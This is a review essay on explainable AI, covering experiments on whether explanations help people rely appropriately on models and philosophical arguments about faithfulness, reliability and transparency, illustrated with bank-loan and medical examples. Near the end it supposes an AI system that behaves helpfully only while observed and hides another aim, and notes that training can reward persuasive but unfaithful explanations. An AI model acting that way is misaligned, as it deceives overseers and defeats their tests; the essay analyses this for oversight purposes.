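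One cause they suggest is that people can see many of a device's parts and mistake seeing them for knowing how it works. An explanation on a screen could have the same effect. A loan officer who reads "late payments: −30, debt ratio: −35" sees the parts of a calculation and may feel that she knows how the model works. She might notice the gap only when somebody asks what a third late payment would do to an applicant with twice the income. She could answer if the model were the three-term rule, but if it were a network whose inputs interact, she couldn't answer from the two numbers alone.

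Rozenblit and Keil studied people's understanding of household devices, so applying their findings to AI is an inference. As an easy precaution, it still suggests having people predict a few outputs before asking them whether they understand the model.

### Do explanations make decisions more accurate?

Bansal and colleagues looked for cases where people working with a model did better than either did alone. They chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good, so that nobody could get the best result by copying the model. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer law school questions, and paid bonuses for accuracy.

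On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw the model's answer and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words LIME identified as most influential. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

For beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the model's answer improved people's performance when the model was right and worsened it when the model was wrong. For book reviews, however, explanations improved performance by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily spot most of the model's mistakes on book reviews, and so learned to rely on it less.

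They also tried an explanation that presented the case for a second answer whenever the model was unsure. This made people agree less often with the model's uncertain outputs. But people who rightly doubted an output still had to find the correct answer, and final accuracy didn't significantly improve.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reached a similar conclusion by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If people alone average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.64 means people with AI average 76.4.

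That 0.64 was the average gain over people working alone. The combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with a g of −0.23. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison. Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. In one set of experiments the review describes, people classified birds with 81% accuracy and an AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. When similar participants looked for fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone, the AI was 73% accurate, and the combination was 69% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

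Almost none of those experiments used today's generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) therefore used AI agents to find and analyze newer studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, from the 171 results that allowed this comparison). This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation.

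This is the most favourable finding for explanations in either review, but blind trust could produce it too. If the AI performs better than the person, anything that makes people follow it more will improve their results, as when the loan officer went from 66 correct decisions to 72. Vaccaro and colleagues report the link with explanations only for the comparison with people working alone. They call this part of their analysis exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. The automatic extraction adds some uncertainty, because the authors checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

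### Explanations from language models

Language models explain their answers in fluent prose, often without being asked. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether such prose helps people judge which answers are right. They had 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o to exam and trivia questions and estimate the probability that each was correct.

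The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Estimates from people who read the models' usual explanations scored 59–60%, while the models' internal probabilities scored 75–78%. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

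In a second experiment, each person saw explanations of different lengths on different questions. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Some responses were just a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." The longer the text, the more confident people were that the answer was right. But their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones didn't improve. It was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement.

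The wording of an explanation helped readers more than its length did. Steyvers and colleagues selected responses whose wording already matched the model's internal confidence, for example by using "I am not sure" for an answer with a low probability. People who read these responses were better at recognizing which answers were likely to be right. Their own answers to the exam questions didn't become more accurate, because people who doubted the model rarely knew enough to find a better answer.

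These models are now old. Newer ones may give better explanations, but a longer text could still impress readers for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) began with 16 people who answered questions with the help of ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people accepted 9 of those wrong answers. Their average confidence in those 9 cases was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 for right answers they accepted. These cases are too few to establish a rate, but they show that people can feel confident even when they rely on ChatGPT too much.

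In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Half of its responses came with an explanation and half with links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

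The interviews show how contradictions and sources can help people notice wrong answers. ChatGPT told one person that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, and also that both cities had hosted them twice. Anyone can spot that contradiction without knowing Olympic history. Another person asked how many grains of rice would end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. They accepted ChatGPT's answer at first, then checked the sources and found that ChatGPT had assumed the wrong board size. However, people who checked sources still accepted a wrong answer in 4 of 30 cases.

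### Explanations that let people check the answer

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people overrely on AI partly because checking its answers is too much work. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, many people will reasonably skip the check. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named the correct exit 80% of the time, and in some conditions it also highlighted a path to the exit it named. When the AI named the wrong exit, the highlighted path went through a wall.

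The highlighted path didn't measurably reduce overreliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, with 50 rows and 50 columns, it did, and people's answers became more accurate. Following a line is far easier than solving a maze of that size. Writing the same path out in words, such as "left, up, right," was no better than giving no explanation, since people had to trace each direction through the maze.

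Overreliance fell to zero when the line through the maze turned blue after crossing a wall, though only 15 people saw that version. It also fell when the researchers paid 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent. These results show that overreliance depends on effort and reward. But the researchers put an obvious mistake in the explanation for every wrong answer, and real systems often give flawless-looking explanations for wrong answers.

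Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. They compiled 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the others, the combination didn't do better. In the remaining three it did, but showing the AI's confidence without an explanation had also worked. Because Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known, the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

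In a maze, for example, a legal path proves that an exit is reachable. If the path is illegal, the explanation is wrong, but another path might still lead to the same exit. One path isn't enough to show which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that the shortest paths to all three would help. The reader could then compare their lengths, but would still have to trust that each path was the shortest.

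Mathematical proofs fit the argument well. Suppose a system claims that 8,051 is not a prime number because 83 × 97 = 8,051. Finding those factors takes some work, but one multiplication confirms them. It doesn't matter whether the system found them by calculation, memory or luck, so the explanation can be useful even if it isn't faithful. Fok and Weld accept this for single decisions. The claim that 8,053 is prime is harder to check, because a reader without more advanced methods would have to try every prime up to 89 as a divisor.

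Readers must also be able to follow a proof to check an answer with it. Fok and Weld take this condition from research on groups, where a member with the right answer can convince the others only if they know enough to recognize that it is right.

A diagnosis is usually harder to verify. If a system reports lung cancer but highlights a mark outside the lung on the scan, a doctor has good reason to distrust the diagnosis. But a highlight inside the lung doesn't confirm the cancer, because the system may have used a relevant part of the scan and still produced the wrong diagnosis. Even when the explanation is clearly bad, the diagnosis may be right, so the doctor has to examine the scan from scratch and saves no time.

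Some medical outputs are easier to check than others. If a system reports a broken bone and marks the location, a doctor can look there and may see a fracture she had overlooked. The mark helps because it directs her to evidence she can judge. Scores for how much each part of the image contributed to the output may not direct her to such evidence, even if they describe the computation correctly.

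When nobody can check individual outputs this way, people can still test the system as a whole. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes that experts compare a system's predictions with established knowledge and real outcomes instead of explaining them afterwards. It distinguishes trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance on a system that has performed consistently. Such tests can show a bank how often its credit model is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about a particular applicant. An explanation may help the loan officer spot an error in the applicant's file, but she can't use it to verify a prediction of default, because whether the applicant would repay depends on future events.

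## Whether an explained output can stand in for an understood process

A bank that cannot understand how its neural network works may still be able to explain each loan refusal and show that the network has rarely been wrong about past borrowers. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this is an acceptable substitute for understanding how the network works.

### Why a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

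Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that it is not, at least when a decision has serious consequences. Her argument has three premises:

- An explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, so people could use it and discard the original.
- Any simpler explanation is wrong for some inputs.
- Nobody can be certain whether the explanation they are reading is one of the wrong ones.

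She concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model behind it.

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that copies most of the first one's outputs. Suppose the bank summarizes its network as "refuse anyone with two or more late payments", and this summary agrees with the network on 900 of 1,000 applicants. The explanation is then wrong for the other 100.

The premise that a completely faithful explanation would be the model holds for explanations of everything a model does, but not for an explanation of one output. Suppose an applicant with one late payment, a debt ratio of 35% and an income of €20,000 reaches the last step of the bank's four-step rule list, which refuses her. The list approves only people who earn over €30,000, so it refuses everyone with her income, whatever their debts or late payments. "You earn €30,000 or less" is therefore a complete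 reason for this refusal, although it is much shorter than the list. *No silver bullet* makes the related argument that even models people call interpretable need explanations.

A true statement about one output can still explain too little. Rudin shows two saliency maps for a photo of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same. Both may correctly mark the pixels that mattered, but they don't explain why the network would choose one label over the other.

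The bank can find some of the summary's errors easily. It has the network's output for every applicant, so it can identify the 100 cases in which the summary disagrees and withhold the explanation there. Errors are harder to find in the other 900, because the summary may match the network's output for the wrong reason.

Rudin's example of this is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race at all, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. A rule that mentions race could then predict the scores fairly well without describing how COMPAS calculates them. She would call such results trends or summaries of predictions,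 which seems right. An auditor who wants to know whether two groups get different scores needs such a trend, and would be wrong only to treat it as a description of how the scores are calculated.

People sensibly rely on weather forecasts that are wrong more than 10% of the time, so it is too strong to conclude that nobody can trust an explanation with a 10% error rate. That conclusion is more convincing for parole, especially if a readable model would do as well. Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Where a readable model performs about as well, a court or bank gains little by accepting the risk of a wrong explanation.

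### Explanations that are false in places

Will Fleisher accepts that explanations such as LIME's use different computations from the original model and sometimes don't match its outputs. He argues that they can still give significant understanding, because scientists learn a great deal from models that are false in places.

His best-known example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to its amount n and temperature T, with R as a constant. It treats molecules as if they took up no space and didn't attract one another. The van der Waals equation corrects for both. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in 24.6 litres, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 1.00 atmosphere and the van der Waals equation gives 0.997. For the same gas in half a litre, the two equations give about 49 and 39.5 atmospheres. The false assumptions hardly matter in the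 first case, and they help a student see how pressure depends on volume and temperature.

Some idealizations are more drastic. To explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours, biologists have used a model with an infinite population that reproduces asexually. No such bats exist, but the assumptions remove the effects of chance and make it easier to see how sharing benefits a bat if others share with it in return. Fleisher argues that LIME works similarly. It replaces a complicated function with a weighted sum, and it greys out the parts of a picture that made little difference to the output so that people can concentrate on the parts that did.

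This is a good reply to the claim that an explanation must be exact to be useful. But physicists know roughly when the gas law fails because they can check it against measurements of real gases, and the reader of a bank's letter can't check its explanation in this way. Fleisher acknowledges that explanation methods often disagree and that well-supported uses may be rare at present. He argues that nothing in principle prevents these methods from giving understanding, but a bank needs more than that to defend a letter it has already sent.

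Whether an omission matters depends on what the reader will do with the explanation. The bank that penalizes people born abroad, for example, might tell one of them only that another €5,000 of income would have been enough. If she wants the loan next year and the model stays the same, the omission does her no harm, because the higher income would get her the loan. If she wants to challenge the refusal as discriminatory, the bank has left out the fact she needs. She can't tell whether the omission matters to her, because she doesn't know what the bank left out. Fleisher himself says that a bank that owes an applicant a reason must give the actual reason for its decision.

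### Relying on a proven record

According to the argument from reliability, explanations are less important. People are justified in believing the results of a reliable process, and tests can show that a process is reliable even if nobody can follow it. So people can be justified in relying on an opaque model.

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) develops this argument for computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to check. Its view, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory of knowledge by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. It holds that a person is justified in believing a claim about a simulation's results if the belief comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that tends to lead people to true beliefs rather than false ones. Goldman compares this to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good coffee, tomorrow's will probably be good too,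 whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was luck.

Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether the results match measurements
- comparisons between differently built models, such as a simulation of an epidemic that represents individual Italians and one that represents whole populations linked by travel
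- the history of successes and failures with earlier implementations
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself

They also want evidence that each of these sources is reliable, but admit they can't say where this chain of evidence ends. A bank could use the same sources, though agreement between networks would be weak evidence if they all learned from the same faulty records.

Alex John London makes a similar case for medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know how lithium stabilizes mood. Surgeons, by contrast, removed as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients because of a plausible theory that trials later showed was false. London calls a general preference for simpler models over more accurate ones a "lethal prejudice", because worse diagnoses harm patients. He wants regulators to restrict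 each system to the tasks for which tests have established its accuracy.

London applies this to the pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. He thinks the prediction was accurate and the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed intensive care. He is right about the mistake, but doctors noticed the problem because they could read the model's rule. The model would have passed a standard accuracy test. A trial in which doctors followed its predictions might also have revealed the problem, but only if they sent patients with asthma and pneumonia home.

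*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against the charge of lethal prejudice. Blackman, who reviewed the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously in medicine, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. That distinction makes sense because a doctor who examines the patient can sometimes catch an error that the system's record did not predict.

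The main objection is that a record covers only the conditions in which people collected it. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe an experiment with networks that detected a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on X-rays set aside for testing, but lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The images of infected and uninfected patients had come from different sources, and the networks had learned to recognise signs of the source, such as the markers that label the left and right sides of the body.

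Durán and Formanek could reply that they expect a reliable process to work again only in a similar situation. But the new hospitals looked similar to anyone who assumed that the networks examined lungs. People can't judge which differences between hospitals matter without some idea of what the networks respond to. Saliency maps had highlighted the side markers, and swapping a marker between an infected and an uninfected patient's image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. Explaining the output and checking the explanation by intervention thus revealed a limit that the original record didn't show.

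### Whether people meet the same standard

We accept a loan officer's reasons without examining her brain. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, states the argument this way:

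- Opaque AI decision makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
- If so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

There is good evidence that people are less transparent than they seem. For example, shoppers gave false reasons for choosing between identical stockings. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think that people demand more transparency from algorithms than from people partly because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide (described in Emma Young, British Psychological Society, 2022).

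But people can answer for their decisions even when their inner workings are opaque. Busuioc, in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), distinguishes accountability from merely providing information because accountability lets others question and challenge the reasoning behind a decision. A lawyer can ask a loan officer why she approved another applicant with the same debts, compare her answer with the files, and hold her to it later. If she lies under oath, she risks punishment. A language model will also answer the lawyer's questions, but no comparable threat gives it a reason to tell the truth, and it may stop applying the principle it stated when the case changes slightly, as GPT-5.2 did in the dilemma about the car.

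Cross-examination has limits as well. An officer who doesn't know her own reasons can give a false account that stays consistent throughout questioning, and no court can rerun her decision with one fact changed, as a bank can with its model. In this respect, a model can be more open to examination than a person, but that helps the applicant only if the bank lets her or someone acting for her run the model.

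The other premise is weaker. Even if people and models were equally opaque, it might be reasonable to want more transparency from both, and a bank can more easily choose a readable model than make its staff's thought processes readable. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard and identify two kinds of situations that call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

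One reason to expect more from a model than from a person is that a single model can make decisions for a whole organization. If one of a bank's 200 loan officers has a hidden prejudice, an applicant refused by that officer may have better luck at another branch. She would face the same hidden bias at every branch if they all used one model.

### Explanation as communication

Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, questions the assumption that an explanation should reveal a process. She draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that listeners in a conversation form their own thoughts in response to what the speaker says, rather than receiving the speaker's thoughts. On this view, someone who explains a decision restates it in a way that gives the listener more to work with, and the explanation succeeds if the listener understands enough to respond, object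 or take the matter further.

A system could therefore produce its explanations separately from its outputs, and even use different information for them. Developers wouldn't have to make the original model simpler or less accurate. Esposito wants such explanations to give people a form of control by letting them explore, verify and contest the results.

Control requires more than an explanation the listener can make sense of. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant because of her postcode but tells her that her debt ratio is too high. She understands, objects that her debts are normal for her age, and asks how far she would have to reduce them. The conversation has gone well by Esposito's standard, but the bank will still refuse her if she pays off her debts.

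Training could make this problem worse. Developers can reward a model for explanations that people find clear and persuasive, but people usually can't tell whether those explanations are faithful. The model may then learn to satisfy listeners without describing its own decisions more accurately. Esposito concedes that a successful explanation doesn't mean people will use the results in the right way, and leaves that question to research on responsible AI. That separation is hard to maintain if the purpose of explaining is control. A better standard would require the bank's reasons to pass a test. If the bank says the debt ratio counted, lowering the ratio given to the model should change the score.

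Some explanations are useful without passing this test. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve doctors' functional understanding of a system, make doctors more accurate when they work with AI, and help them justify their decisions. The experiments on human decisions give only mixed support for the gain in accuracy. The argument about justification is stronger, because a patient can assess the medical grounds for a treatment whether or not the system used them. It doesn't extend to the refused applicant, who wants to know the bank's actual reasons.

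### From the model to the world

Researchers also explain models to learn about the things the models predict. A biologist might train a network to recognise diseased cells, examine which features it relies on, and hope to learn something about the disease.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan distinguishes understanding *of* a model, which means knowing how the model works, from understanding *with* a model, which means using it to learn about the world. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) reports her view that people can gain the second kind of understanding even if the model is opaque. The obstacle is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon being studied. Without such evidence, the model can at most suggest how the phenomenon might work. As the evidence improves, scientists may be able to say how it actually works.

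Oh and Jin argue that even a perfectly reliable model and a perfectly faithful explanation don't supply this evidence. Let f be the phenomenon, h the model trained to predict it, and g an explanation of h. Researchers test reliability by comparing h's outputs with f's, and faithfulness by comparing g with h. Neither comparison examines how f produces its outcomes, so neither can show that f and h work alike. For example, the adding program that uses a table gives the right sums, but a faithful description of its table doesn't show how people add.

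The networks that relied on side markers failed at new hospitals, so more testing could expose them. Oh and Jin then consider a clue that never fails. Suppose sick patients lie on the X-ray table differently from healthy ones in every hospital that researchers can test. A network that recognises the disease and one that recognises the posture would make the same predictions everywhere. One sick patient who lay like a healthy person would show which clue a network uses, but by assumption no such patient turns up. Researchers would have to separate the two clues themselves, either by adding signs of disease to an image without changing the posture, or by finding a ward that positions every patient the same way. To do either, they must already know something about the disease or about how hospitals take X-rays.

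The problem remains even if the model uses no misleading clue and gives the right output for every possible input. One such model could work the way the phenomenon does, while another could reach the same outputs by different steps. If two scientists each had a faithful explanation of one of these models and took it to describe the phenomenon, the first would be right and the second wrong. Both would have the same grounds for their belief, so the first would be right only by luck.

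Developers could try to avoid this by building known causes into the model, so that it must calculate the same intermediate quantities that occur in the natural process. Oh and Jin reply that the knowledge then comes from the developers' assumptions and not from the model. The model could still calculate each quantity in a way that differs from the natural process.

Oh and Jin's argument is convincing about mechanisms, but they seem to go too far in saying that reliability and faithfulness can't establish counterfactual relations either. If researchers have tested a model against experiments in which they changed a drug's dose and measured the result, the model's record is direct evidence of what would happen at other doses within the tested range, though it wouldn't show how the drug works. Oh and Jin might answer that such experiments are evidence from outside the model, which is fair,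 but then the disagreement is partly about what counts as a test of reliability.

Oh had earlier defended post-hoc explanations as a legitimate way to gain scientific knowledge, provided researchers test what the explanations suggest. This is compatible with the later argument, because in both the decisive evidence comes from studying the phenomenon.

### Which purposes an explained output serves

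A faithful explanation gives an applicant the reason she needs to contest a bank's decision, even if she doesn't know how the network represents her income. She also needs the complete record of what the bank entered about her. Rudin notes that typing errors seem to be common in the forms for COMPAS. If a form has 130 entries and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. A list of the four most important factors could easily omit the incorrect entry. People may also need to know what a system ignores. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and a judge who assumes that it does could misjudge the risk even with a faithful list of every factor it used.

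An explained output can tell an engineer where to start looking for a fault. With the X-ray networks, the explanation was enough to find the cause, because the fault lay in how people had collected the images. They could address it by taking images of infected and uninfected patients from the same hospitals, without tracing the networks' internal calculations. If an adding program stops carrying, a list of wrong sums shows the pattern of the error, but the engineer must examine the program to find the faulty step. An unfaithful explanation can lead her to look in the wrong place. Rudin adds that a separate explanation model gives engineers two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

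Someone who knows that a network relies on side markers can predict trouble at a hospital that places them differently, even if the network's record so far is excellent. But an explanation of past outputs may not cover what happens when several inputs change together. Feature attributions are a poor guide even to small changes, since the impossibility theorem shows that they need not reveal whether raising an input raises the output. For conditions unlike the tested ones, people need new tests or an account of the process that shows where it stops working, as the table stops working at 99. They also need to know what inputs the new conditions will bring, which they can't learn by studying the model.

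Suppose an AI system helps people only because it is under observation, and would pursue another aim if it could do so safely. By analogy with Oh and Jin's reasoning about posture, this system and an honest one could have identical test records, because they differ only in situations that the tests don't include. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests, people can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 0.3% of situations like those tested. That figure doesn't apply to situations in which the system could safely pursue its other aim.

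Explaining the outputs may not distinguish the two systems either. Both help because a user asked, and both would act differently if the request changed, so attributions and counterfactuals could be the same for both. Written reasoning might expose a plan that is too complex to carry out without writing out the steps. Testers can also stage a situation in which misbehaviour seems safe, but they have to guess the right situation, and a system that recognised the test could still behave well. Examining the network might reveal a hidden aim, but proving that there is none would require explaining nearly everything that could influence the system's behaviour, and current methods leave much of the computation unexplained.

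When researchers use an AI system to learn science, an explained output gives them a hypothesis. If a reliable network recognises a disease from a faint pattern at the edge of the lungs, doctors have a reason to look there, but they don't yet know whether the pattern comes from the disease, the treatment or the way patients lie on the table. Tracing the network's whole computation would describe the pattern more precisely, but doctors would still have to study patients to find out what causes it.
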